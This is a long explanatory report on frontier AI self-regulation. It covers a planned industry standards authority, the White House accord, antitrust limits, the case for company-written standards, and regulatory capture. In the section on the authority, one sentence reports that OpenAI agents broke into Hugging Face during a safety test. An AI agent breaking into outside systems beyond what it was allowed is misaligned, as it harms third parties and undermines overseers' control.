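OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most public details about the planned body come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information for an article on 24 September. They said it was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and was intended to launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They also said it would work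 without government oversight, which is the largest change since July. By early December the companies had apparently not launched it.

The authority would reportedly go further than the Forum. It would support tests by outside organisations before a company releases a model. It would also write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents. Incident reporting became more urgent after OpenAI agents, during a safety test, broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-source AI software. A common rule could define what counts as an incident and how soon a company must disclose it.

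Another function would be to turn developers' past promises into specific practices. For example, the companies that promised at the Seoul summit to define intolerable risks have each been free to choose their own wording. The authority could require them all to measure uplift against the same baseline. Whether it would is unknown, because the reports describe the task but not the resulting rules.

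The authority would also set qualifications for the outside auditors who check AI developers. All three companies have voluntarily agreed with the White House to hire an auditor by 31 December, so they could start hiring before anyone has agreed on the qualifications.

In September, the working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing. According to 李, some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to keep up with frontier models and wanted to add to its tests. Nobody had settled how to divide the work. An industry body that replaced CAISI's biology tests might do them worse, because CAISI is part of the government and can work with classified information about weapons. The testing might improve if an industry body paid for more computing power and staff and also shared the results with CAISI.

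The authority's membership and the models its standards would cover are also undecided. The authority would write the criteria for deciding which models need an assessment. The Information's sources did not expect the first round to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though the standards could apply to these developers later if their models became capable enough. Leaving them out at first would make the authority easier to launch, but users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and its developer can't withdraw it after release. An attacker could choose a model from a developer outside the authority, just as a customer can order DNA from a company outside the gene synthesis consortium.

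Smaller developers fear the opposite, that the authority will cover them without giving them a say. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers on 13 September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez agreed that AI needed guardrails but objected to who would write them. Cohere competes with all three companies, so it would gain from weaker rules for small developers. But small DNA suppliers could have made a similar complaint about the five large suppliers' protocol in 2009.

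Stan found that the reports set out no enforcement powers. 信報's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* describes the planned standards as voluntary. FINRA can discipline brokers because US law requires them to belong to a self-regulator, but no law would require an AI developer to join this authority. The authority could presumably expel a member, but expulsion would do the member little harm unless customers, insurers or governments came to expect membership.

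The lack of a supervisor also affects how hard the authority would work. Thomas argues that a self-regulator under no pressure does best to write one set of rules that meets its obligations and then stop. To prevent this, Thomas proposes a credible threat that a public agency will write the rule if industry doesn't. Congress or a future president could still make that threat, but the planned authority would have no supervisor to set a deadline or reject a weak draft.

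The choice of leaders might compensate for some of this. People discussed for its senior posts reportedly included Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. The working group also considered Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as scientific advisers. The Information's sources cautioned that nobody had yet approached some of them. An adviser with Barnes's record of criticising developers could embarrass them over a weak test, though advisers don't usually have a vote.

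A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was less hopeful, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new institution, which doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with leaders of six companies: Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Huang of Nvidia and Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the Forum's members, did not sign. The signatories included both executives who had reportedly helped stall the second executive order, which suggests they found the accord much easier to accept than a regulator.

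The accord has four voluntary steps. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes three: each company will put "robust internal controls" in place, work with an independent external auditor to assess whether they are effective, and set up a board committee to study the auditors' reports. The fourth is probably an internal team to monitor model safety, which appears in the later list of deadlines. The signatories left open the possibility of turning these steps into law "over time".

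Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. According to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, he added that the companies would be "policing each other". But none of the steps gives one company a way to inspect another. Each company checks itself and hires its own auditor. Some signatories were already doing some of what they promised, so outsiders will find it hard to tell how much the accord changes.

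The accord set no dates, but Trump's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, agreed on some with the companies in early December, and the White House published them on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. Unlike these dates, most of what is known about the planned authority does not come from the White House's own statement.

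Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the steps is also awkward, because each company can write its minimum standards after hiring the auditor who will check them. It can also set the minimum as low as it likes, so the six companies could meet every deadline with six different standards. Still, the deadlines make it easier to embarrass a company that does nothing. By February 2027, anyone will be able to ask each company for its auditor's name and the text of its standards.

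### How the work is divided

All three efforts promise safety standards, but each leaves different parts of the work to the individual companies.

| Task | Frontier Model Forum | Planned authority, as reported | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting the standard | Publishes shared guidance that members may ignore | Would write common voluntary standards | Each company writes its own |
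| Deciding how much risk is acceptable | Each company | Not specified | Each company |
| Testing models | Members test their own, with advice on methods | Would support outside tests and might run its own | Each company, with a new internal team |
| Auditing the tests | Publishes guidance on outside assessment | Would set auditors' qualifications | An external auditor that the company hires, and a board committee |
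| Punishing breaches | No stated power | Not specified | No penalties |

The planned authority would add the most, particularly in drafting and testing. But none of the three has said publicly how much added risk of a biological attack is too much. Common standards could make this gap harder to notice, because if every developer ran the same tests and hired a certified auditor, the public might reasonably assume that someone had also agreed on what counts as a pass.

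The three efforts could complement each other, with the Forum developing test methods, the authority turning them into standards, and the accord's auditors checking whether companies follow them. Nobody has announced such an arrangement, and the groups' memberships only partly overlap. Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take part in all three. Nvidia and SpaceX signed the accord but are not among the Forum's known members or the authority's founders.

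### What competitors may lawfully agree

A company can slow down on its own whenever it likes, but competitors face legal trouble if they agree to slow down together. OpenAI acted on its own when it halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing progress sometimes meant not training a model.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A company that loses a private lawsuit can owe three times the damage it caused.

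Courts would almost certainly judge an agreement on how to measure uplift under the rule of reason, and would probably uphold it, because the companies would still compete on price and quality. Incident reporting should be fairly safe too, as long as the companies don't use it to exchange prices or release plans. A pact among three leading developers not to train larger models for six months is much riskier, since it looks like a limit on output. The legal risk of an agreed threshold is somewhere in between, because the threshold determines when each company adds safeguards, but also delays products if those safeguards take months to build.

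A joint pause by AI developers might violate antitrust law even if its purpose were safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that argument because the law already assumed that competition was in the public interest. AI developers could argue that their case differs because the harm would fall on people who never bought the product, but they would be taking a large legal risk by relying on a court to agree.

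Companies can also break antitrust law by using standards to keep rivals out, so Gomez's word "cartel" is a legal accusation as well as an insult. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote against plastic conduit, which a competitor sold. They won the vote, but the Supreme Court ruled against them. A rule that only the largest AI developers could afford to meet might lead to a similar lawsuit, especially if those developers had written it without their competitors.

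A 2004 US law gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust liability. Courts must judge their standards work under the rule of reason, and a body that has notified the government is liable only for actual damages if it loses. To qualify, a body must have open procedures, a balance of interests and an appeals process. The protection does not extend to the companies that take part. An authority run by three developers would struggle to show that its interests were balanced.

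Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for safety coordination, in a law that would also set up a supervised self-regulatory organisation. Until then, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on national security supplies, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among AI developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability.

This is a serious problem for the authority the three companies are reportedly planning. Hassabis's July proposal included a coordinated slowdown, and when Amodei called for a slower pace of development on 12 September, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly supported the idea. Those statements are not an agreement, but a rival or customer could cite them as evidence of one if the companies then slowed down at the same time. Without a government sponsor, the authority would have the least legal protection for a coordinated slowdown,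 which might be its most important step in an emergency.

Antitrust law does not explain the other gaps in the plan. It allows the three companies to publish their drafts for comment, give outsiders a majority on the board, and invite smaller developers to help write the rules. All of these steps would probably lower the companies' legal risk.

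## What is the case for letting companies write the standards?

AI company leaders rarely argue that industry should govern itself alone. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote that "No company, industry, or government can meet this challenge alone" and called for mandatory national safety rules. Six days later, OpenAI confirmed it was working with two competitors on a standards body of their own. Anyone who argues that companies should write the standards therefore has to show that, at least for now, companies would write them better than public officials would.

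### Expertise

AI companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models, and they have access to the models before anyone else does. A rule-maker without that knowledge may test for the wrong abilities or demand safeguards that don't work.

Independent experts accept much of this argument. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and two co-authors write that an oversight body's scarcest resource will be people who can test frontier models properly, and that this expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. But outsiders know less partly because companies control access to the models, so companies could reduce the shortage by granting more access. AI developers also aren't the main experts on biological weapons, since much of that knowledge is in governments and specialist laboratories.

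Defenders can reply that access alone wouldn't be enough, because a regulator could receive a model and still have nobody able to test it. Hassabis would use industry money to hire top researchers, who would eventually write tests without the developers' help. On this view, the argument from expertise gets weaker as the public side hires its own testers.

### Speed

AI tests can become useless within months, and legislatures often take years to pass a law. One argument for letting a private body write the standards is that it can revise them whenever its members agree. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months.

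But a body that can tighten its rules quickly can loosen them at the same speed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that when one AI developer weakens its standards, its competitors have a commercial reason to follow. Government agencies can also move faster than legislatures. The National Institutes of Health, for example, relaxed its genetic engineering rules three times in under three years.

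A law can also set the main duty and leave the details to a document that is easier to change. The EU's AI Act does this through technical standards and codes of practice, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that industry has a substantial role in shaping both. But the existing standards don't yet adequately cover AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, so leaving the details to experts doesn't guarantee that the standards will keep up with the technology.

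### Confidentiality

A good test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon has to cover the steps where attackers usually fail. If the test were published, attackers could learn from it what to work on. The argument is that a few companies should develop the standard among themselves because they can share such details privately. The Frontier Model Forum makes the first part of this argument when it explains why it limits what it publishes.

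The small group that is needed could include people from outside the companies, since officials and outside scientists with security clearances can keep secrets too. In autumn 2024, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) brought together more than 50 experts from AI companies, universities and biosecurity organisations in two working groups on AI and biology, according to Teran, writing for NTI. They discussed safeguards and priorities, which are easier to share across organisations than the results of a dangerous test.

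Companies might answer that governments would use the findings for their own purposes or classify too much. The Council on Foreign Relations paper shares some of this concern, and warns that a badly designed body could become an arm of the intelligence agencies without the agencies' legal protections. It also predicts that any body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. That danger exists whether companies or officials run the body, and is a reason to choose members for their security as well as their expertise.

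### Reach across borders

National laws are hard to enforce abroad, but large companies buy and sell almost everywhere. If they adopt a common standard, it can apply in countries whose governments have done nothing. Andrew King, a business scholar who studies self-regulation, argues in the Tuck School of Business's *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* that "firms can regulate where nations cannot."

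Industry-led standards have worked for canned tuna. StarKist, the world's largest tuna processor, decided to buy only tuna caught under rules that protect dolphins, and its two main American rivals soon did the same. Fishing fleets had to follow the rules or lose their biggest customers. By 2007 fishing killed about 3,000 dolphins a year, down from 80,000, though American law and diplomacy also helped. The canners could put pressure on the fleets because they bought from them, but AI developers are sellers, so their customers would have to apply similar pressure.

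*Beyond Training* (2026) compares four approaches to governing AI models once they are in use. It rates industry self-regulation the weakest, because self-regulation can't bind companies that stay out or people who run open-weight models themselves. A law would also be hard to enforce against those people, but it could bind every company that sells in the market it covers.

In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a US-led international forum that would supply AI to countries and companies that follow its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Access to this AI would give outsiders a reason to join, provided they can't get a similar model elsewhere. But governments would also take part in the forum, so the proposal is a better argument for an international agreement than for a private one.

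### Shared reputation

When the public can't tell careful companies from careless ones, an accident at one company hurts them all. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the founding chairman of the US nuclear industry's safety body said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Each company therefore has a reason to make sure its competitors are careful, and a common standard is one way to do that.

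In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) tested this idea on the US chemical industry. They measured how far chemical companies' share prices moved from their expected level in the five days after an accident at another company. Before 1984, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their share price. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people that year, the loss rose to about 1.1 percent. It became negligible after the industry's trade association started a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care in 1989.

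The results are good evidence that investors treated the companies as sharing a reputation. They are weaker evidence that the code made anyone safer, because the study measured how investors reacted to accidents rather than how often accidents happened. Barnett and King checked whether fading memories of Bhopal explained the change and found no sign that they did. But investors might have become calmer because the industry had improved its public relations and emergency response.

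A company that cuts corners also keeps all the savings, while its competitors bear part of the damage to the industry's reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that this will make AI developers much less careful than they should be, even though one careless developer could devastate the whole industry. Carelessness may also be harder to trace in AI than in other industries. A chemical company usually can't hide an explosion, but after a biological attack, people might never learn whether the attacker used an AI model, or which one.

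Supporters of self-regulation can accept this and argue that it is why companies need a common body, since none of them can protect the industry's reputation alone. That is a good reason to form one, but it doesn't guarantee that the members will set strict standards, because a merely reassuring standard might protect their share prices as well as an effective one would.

### A model for later law

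Legislators often don't know which precautions are possible or what they cost. Companies should therefore try standards before the law requires them, so that they can find out and legislators can then adopt what worked.

DuPont made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer. In 1988 it offered to stop by 1999, according to *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article in Regulation magazine by the economist Thomas Lyon. At the time, a treaty required only a 50 percent cut. DuPont's offer suggested to governments that a complete phase-out was affordable, and in 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000. Anthropic's stricter biological safeguards could have a similar effect, since the company has reported that they were feasible at reasonable cost.

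DuPont also had a large lead in making substitutes for CFCs and gained more than any competitor from the tighter treaty. A law modelled on the leading company's practice can harm its rivals without doing much for the public. Lyon thinks the environmental benefits probably outweighed any loss of competition in this case, but doesn't expect that to be true in general.

Governments can reduce this danger by changing an industry standard before adopting it. AI executives offered G7 leaders an arrangement in which their companies would share oversight with governments through common standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer, but with governments and civil society helping to write the standards, and with the standards made enforceable.

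### When a voluntary standard heads off a law

A voluntary standard can also prevent the law it was supposed to prepare for. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a game between companies and citizens. Companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to campaign for a law, which takes time and money. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. Companies can work out in advance the smallest voluntary cut that would make a campaign not worthwhile, and offer only that.

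The threat of regulation drives companies' voluntary efforts. Maxwell and colleagues treated higher membership in conservation groups as a sign of a stronger threat, and found in US data that companies cut toxic releases more where membership was higher.

For a single company, a simple condition captures the bargain. Let *v* be the cost of the voluntary standard, *L* the cost of the law, *p* the chance of the law without the standard, and *q* the chance with it. The company gains if:

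*v* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law would cost an AI developer $500 million and has a 40 percent chance of passing. A voluntary standard would cost $80 million and reduce that chance to 15 percent. The reduction is worth 25 percent of $500 million, or $125 million, so the company gains $45 million. If the law had only a 5 percent chance of passing and the standard reduced it to 2 percent, the benefit would be $15 million and the company would lose $65 million. (This assumes that money spent on the standard doesn't also count towards complying with the law. If it does, the company can afford to do somewhat more.)

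The condition does not include safety. Suppose the law would prevent 100 expected deaths a year, a strong voluntary standard would prevent 40, and a weak one, costing $30 million, would prevent 20. Suppose also that either standard would reduce the chance that the law passes by the same amount.

| | No standard | Strong standard | Weak standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the standard | $0 | $80 million | $30 million |
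| Chance of the law | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| Company's total expected cost | $200 million | $155 million | $105 million |
| Expected deaths prevented per year | 40 | 49 | 32 |

The strong standard is better for everyone. It has an 85 percent chance of preventing 40 deaths and a 15 percent chance of being replaced by a law that prevents 100, for an average of 49. The weak standard saves the company the most money but prevents eight fewer deaths than would be prevented if the company did nothing. With these odds, the public gains only if a standard prevents at least 30 deaths a year.

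Maxwell and colleagues are more optimistic about how the public fares. In their model, citizens drop a campaign only if the voluntary measures leave them at least as well off as the campaign would have, after subtracting its cost. They would see that the weak standard fell short of this and campaign anyway, so it would reduce the chance of a law by less than assumed in the table.

That depends on citizens knowing what the standard achieves. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter government rules, especially when every company in the industry had joined. The experiments can't show whether a legislature would drop a bill, but they suggest that even a modest voluntary standard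 can weaken demand for a law. People probably know even less about AI safeguards than about pollution.

Lyon argues that the public is still unlikely to lose, because citizens who find a voluntary standard inadequate can campaign later with the resources they saved. This is reasonable for pollution, which people can measure every year, but much less reassuring for biological weapons, where the first clear evidence that a standard was too weak might be an attack. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a model of how companies, activists and regulators respond to each other, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. Delay does more harm when a single failure could kill thousands of people.

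Lyon worries more about voluntary programmes that governments sponsor. Companies have more reason to fight a bill if they expect a mild programme with public support after defeating it. In 1993 the Clinton administration gave up on an energy tax after strong opposition, then offered subsidies and voluntary programmes later that year. The White House's 2026 AI accord also followed a stalled attempt at regulation, but that sequence alone doesn't show that companies opposed the regulator to get the accord.

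### The free-rider problem

Now suppose the industry consists of five similar developers instead of one company. The chance of the law falls from 40 to 15 percent if all five join the standard, but only to 20 percent if one stays out. A company that alone stays out gets a benefit worth $100 million and pays nothing. If it joins the other four, it gets $125 million but pays $80 million, for a net gain of $45 million. Each company would therefore prefer to be the one outside, and if all five stay out, there is no standard.

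Joining reduces the chance of a law by just five percentage points, which is worth $25 million to the company that joins. For joining to be worthwhile, membership must therefore bring the company at least another $55 million, perhaps because large customers or insurers require it. A better reputation isn't a reason to join if non-members share it. Barnett and King found that Responsible Care members got no more protection from other companies' accidents than non-members did.

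Free riding would be less of a problem if one company's absence were enough to restore the full threat of a law, because leaving would then save a company $80 million but cost it $125 million. One absence may have some of this effect, since voluntary programmes have been found to be most persuasive when every company joins. But if one absence did restore the threat, any company could threaten to stay out unless the others weakened the standard.

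If membership brings private benefits, it attracts companies that want them without doing the work. Responsible Care had this problem in its early years, when members monitored themselves and the association had never expelled anyone for failing to comply. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that dirtier companies were generally more likely to join, and that members did not reduce their toxic emissions faster than non-members.

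A club of companies needs entry conditions to keep out those that only want the reputation membership brings, and sanctions to stop members from lowering their standards after they join. The gene synthesis consortium tests companies when they join but has not required later tests. Sanctions are harder for competitors to arrange than entry conditions, partly because of antitrust law, and a company that dislikes them can leave. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concludes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

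Companies adopt a standard to reduce the threat of a law, but that threat also deters members from cheating. If the standard removed the threat completely, members would have much less reason to keep paying.

A government could solve the free-rider problem by making membership compulsory. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes requiring AI developers to buy insurance, preferably from an insurer they own jointly. The insurer would set safety conditions for every developer, and government approval would shield the arrangement from antitrust law. Companies would still do much of the work of setting standards, but they couldn't avoid those standards by staying out.

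### Taking part without having the last word

These arguments make a strong case for involving companies. A standards body would probably write worse rules without their knowledge of the models, their help with tests, and their experience of which safeguards work and what those safeguards cost.

None of these arguments justifies letting companies choose the acceptable level of risk, since that is a question of values, not expertise. They also don't justify letting companies judge their own compliance. Expertise helps a company run a test, but an outsider with enough access and skill can check the result without the same interest in the company passing.

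Company leaders seem to accept part of this. Axios reported in July 2026 that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also wanted a body that could limit access to models it considered too dangerous. They have said less about who should decide what counts as too dangerous.

Biosecurity groups that want companies involved distinguish more clearly between advising on rules and setting them. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), which organisations from countries including the United States, China, Russia and India have endorsed, advises governments to consult AI and biotechnology companies on codes of conduct and any necessary regulations. But it says governments should require the most important safety tests and build their own capacity to test models for dangerous abilities. Where competition stops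 companies from adopting the best safety practices voluntarily, it recommends that governments consider mandates.

This division is hard to maintain in practice because technical choices, such as the baseline for an uplift test, can determine how much risk is acceptable. If companies write the tests, someone else has to approve those choices too.

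## How does capture happen, and how could anyone tell?

A company that helps write the technical parts of a safety standard can change how much risk the standard allows without arguing for a higher limit. Social scientists have studied this kind of influence for more than fifty years, mostly in government agencies. They have found good reasons to expect capture, but they also require strong evidence before concluding that it has happened.

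### Concentrated gains and diffuse costs

Modern capture theory began with the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that industries often want regulation, because a government can keep out competitors or support prices in ways that companies can't manage alone. Many people had assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes Stigler's conclusion that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

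The theory is that companies shape rules because each has enough at stake to act, while each member of the public has too little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weak safety rule saves three companies $100 million each and costs each of 300 million people $3. The public loses $900 million, three times what the companies gain. But each company can afford to have lawyers and engineers work on the rule full time, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon reading a draft to save $3. With biological weapons, a person's loss is even harder to notice, because it is a tiny increase in the chance of a disaster that probably won't happen in any given year.

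*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) points out that capture is a predictable outcome on Stigler's account, and that it need not involve corruption. Officials may simply rely on the people who know most about the product.

Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review, *Regulatory Capture*, defines capture broadly as any process by which special interests affect what the state does, and narrowly as the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies meant to control them. Neither definition fits safety standards very well. The broad one would include a company persuading a regulator to fix a real mistake, and the narrow one would leave out private standards bodies and industries with several competitors.

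*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, distinguishes strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule, or with a completely new rule and agency. Under weak capture, industry influence makes the rule less useful, but the public is still better off with it than without it, which is a reason to repair the rule rather than abolish it.

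### What a charge of capture has to prove

Carpenter's own chapter in that book asks for three things from anyone who alleges capture. As questions, they are:

1. What did the public interest require, on grounds that others could challenge?
2. How did the rule depart from that, in the industry's favour?
3. Did the industry act to bring about the departure, and did its action plausibly cause at least part of it?

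*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar definition, adapted partly from Carpenter and Dal Bó. Under this definition, a bad rule that officials wrote without industry influence is not capture, and neither is successful lobbying for a good rule.

The first question, what regulation should achieve, is already difficult for AI. When Wei and colleagues asked policy experts, they got 14 different goals. People agree more about biological weapons, but not on how much added risk is acceptable, so there is no agreed limit to compare a company's threshold with. If a public body set one, capture would be easier to detect.

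A dispute over EU standards shows how the test works when the public interest is written down. JTC 21, a joint committee of two European standards bodies, is drafting standards that companies can follow to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, says in *Bias baked in* (2025) that large technology companies pushed the committee to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited.

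The AI Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation, so a company could have weighed people's rights against its own profits. That answers the first two questions fairly clearly. The evidence on the third is thinner, since the account of a "big push" comes from an anonymous expert. The push failed. The committee agreed to go through the text line by line, and the European Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for this part of the Act. This was at most an attempt at capture, though the dispute delayed work on the European replacement by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that companies wanted the delay, but they offered no proof.

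The US government's 2009 draft guidance on DNA screening is a harder case. Stephen Maurer, who helped write the German code, reports that the guidance followed heavy lobbying by American suppliers, but officials had their own reasons for a lighter rule and might have chosen it anyway. If lobbying did cause the guidance, and the guidance also halted work on stricter private standards, this would be strong capture, because the public would have been better off with no guidance. One participant's memory isn't enough to settle the matter, but successive drafts and records of meetings with companies could help.

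When companies write a voluntary standard themselves, that fact almost settles the third question. The remaining dispute is over the first two questions and whether the standard has displaced a better law.

### Channels of influence

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts to find out how AI companies influence US policy. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and other civil society groups, including a few in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

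| Channel | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

These numbers measure which channels experts worried about, not how often companies used each one or whether it worked. The sample was small and not random, and an industry lobbyist might have given a different list.

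Control of information can help a company capture its regulators. An official who doesn't know how a company trained or tested a model can hardly dispute what the company says about it. One interviewee pointed out that OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, at a time when other developers were still releasing such details.

Companies might also swamp regulators with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,664 public comments about 40 possible US government actions on AI. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, trade associations and civil society groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Businesses also cited far fewer research articles than websites. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that companies overwhelm regulators through public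 comments alone, but it can't rule out that they do so in private meetings. It also doesn't measure what companies withhold, which is probably the larger problem for biological risk.

Capture can happen when researchers depend on industry for money and staff. University researchers often need computing power that only companies can provide, which gives them a reason to choose projects those companies find useful. One former congressional staffer noted that a company can fund people who already agree with it, so it doesn't have to pay anyone to change their mind. The published research as a whole can therefore lean towards industry even if every researcher is honest.

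Companies have also helped to fund technical staff in Congress. The same former staffer thought that offices with more technical expertise were less likely to favour the most extreme forms of regulation. This could reflect the companies' influence, or better-informed offices may be avoiding bad ideas.

Government testers can depend on companies too. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that the US institute had about a dozen staff and $10 million, and that none of the first three institutes had regulatory powers. Critics worried that the institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

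**Movement between government and industry.** Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticising the technology industry. After co-founding the AI company Mistral, O lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU's AI Act. His change of position is good evidence that his incentives changed, but it doesn't show that he changed the law. The experts disagreed about how much moves between government and industry mattered in AI at the time, though some expected them to increase once governments began enforcing rules. Banning such moves would make it harder for governments to hire the people they need who have built these systems.

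Capture can happen when officials adopt an industry's views because they admire the people in it. One European interviewee said that politicians like to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another said that executives portray outside experts as out of date and industry engineers as the only people who really understand AI. None of the interviewees thought regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as some scholars believe financial regulators did with banks. This form of capture is the hardest to prove because it can happen without anyone asking for anything.

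Capture can happen through the choice of what to measure. In 2023 a US executive order set special requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) object that the order's stated concerns were weapons and cyberattacks, but its requirements depended on computing power. They point out that the Ukrainian military uses far smaller models on modest hardware. They also argue that rules based on computing power give the companies that own most of it more influence over which risks get attention.

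Gupta and Reddie make a good case that computing power is a poor measure of danger, but industry's responsibility for choosing it is less clear. Officials liked the measure because they could count chips and license their export, but could not measure or regulate an attacker's intentions. Companies could also influence how danger is measured through the baseline in an uplift study, which they do choose themselves.

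Capture can happen through rules that rivals cannot afford. Gupta and Reddie note that large developers can pay for reports, secure buildings and outside evaluators, while small laboratories and public-interest researchers often can't. A rule with high fixed costs can therefore help the largest companies even if it applies equally to everyone.

### Who writes the EU's AI standards?

The two European bodies behind JTC 21 don't publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources and found 143 people who appeared to take part.

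| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The group found that 55 percent of the members it identified came from corporations or consultancies. In February 2026, the European Commission answered an inquiry by citing a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But in January 2025 the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still represented the majority.

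Much of this disagreement may come from how consultants are counted. Industry has 54 of the 143 members if the 24 consultants count as independents, and 78 if they count as working for corporate clients. Consultants don't have to publicly declare who pays them, so outsiders can't tell which count is more accurate.

Neither source is complete. The Commission put the committee's size at more than 200, so Corporate Europe Observatory missed many members. Its method may also over-represent consultants, who can win clients by advertising their membership on LinkedIn, while civil servants have less reason to do so. Corporate Europe Observatory itself saw no reason to expect bias. The questionnaire's weakness is that people could describe themselves as independent.

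Better evidence comes from the few national bodies that publish their membership lists. Industry makes up more than half of the AI committees in France, the UK and the Netherlands, including 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch committee. Civil society makes up 4 percent of the French committee and has two of the 89 members of the British one. These committees also matter more, because national delegations vote on the European drafts. The EU funds four organisations to represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental groups, but they have no vote.

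A headcount can also miss who does the work. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people really follow the work and at most five write the text. Another expert had seen delegates from seven countries voice similar opinions before realising they all had the same line manager. If those accounts are typical, a large company needs only a few well-prepared employees to shape a standard. A small but active civil society group could also have more influence than its size would suggest, and a small-business organisation does lead the working group on risk management.

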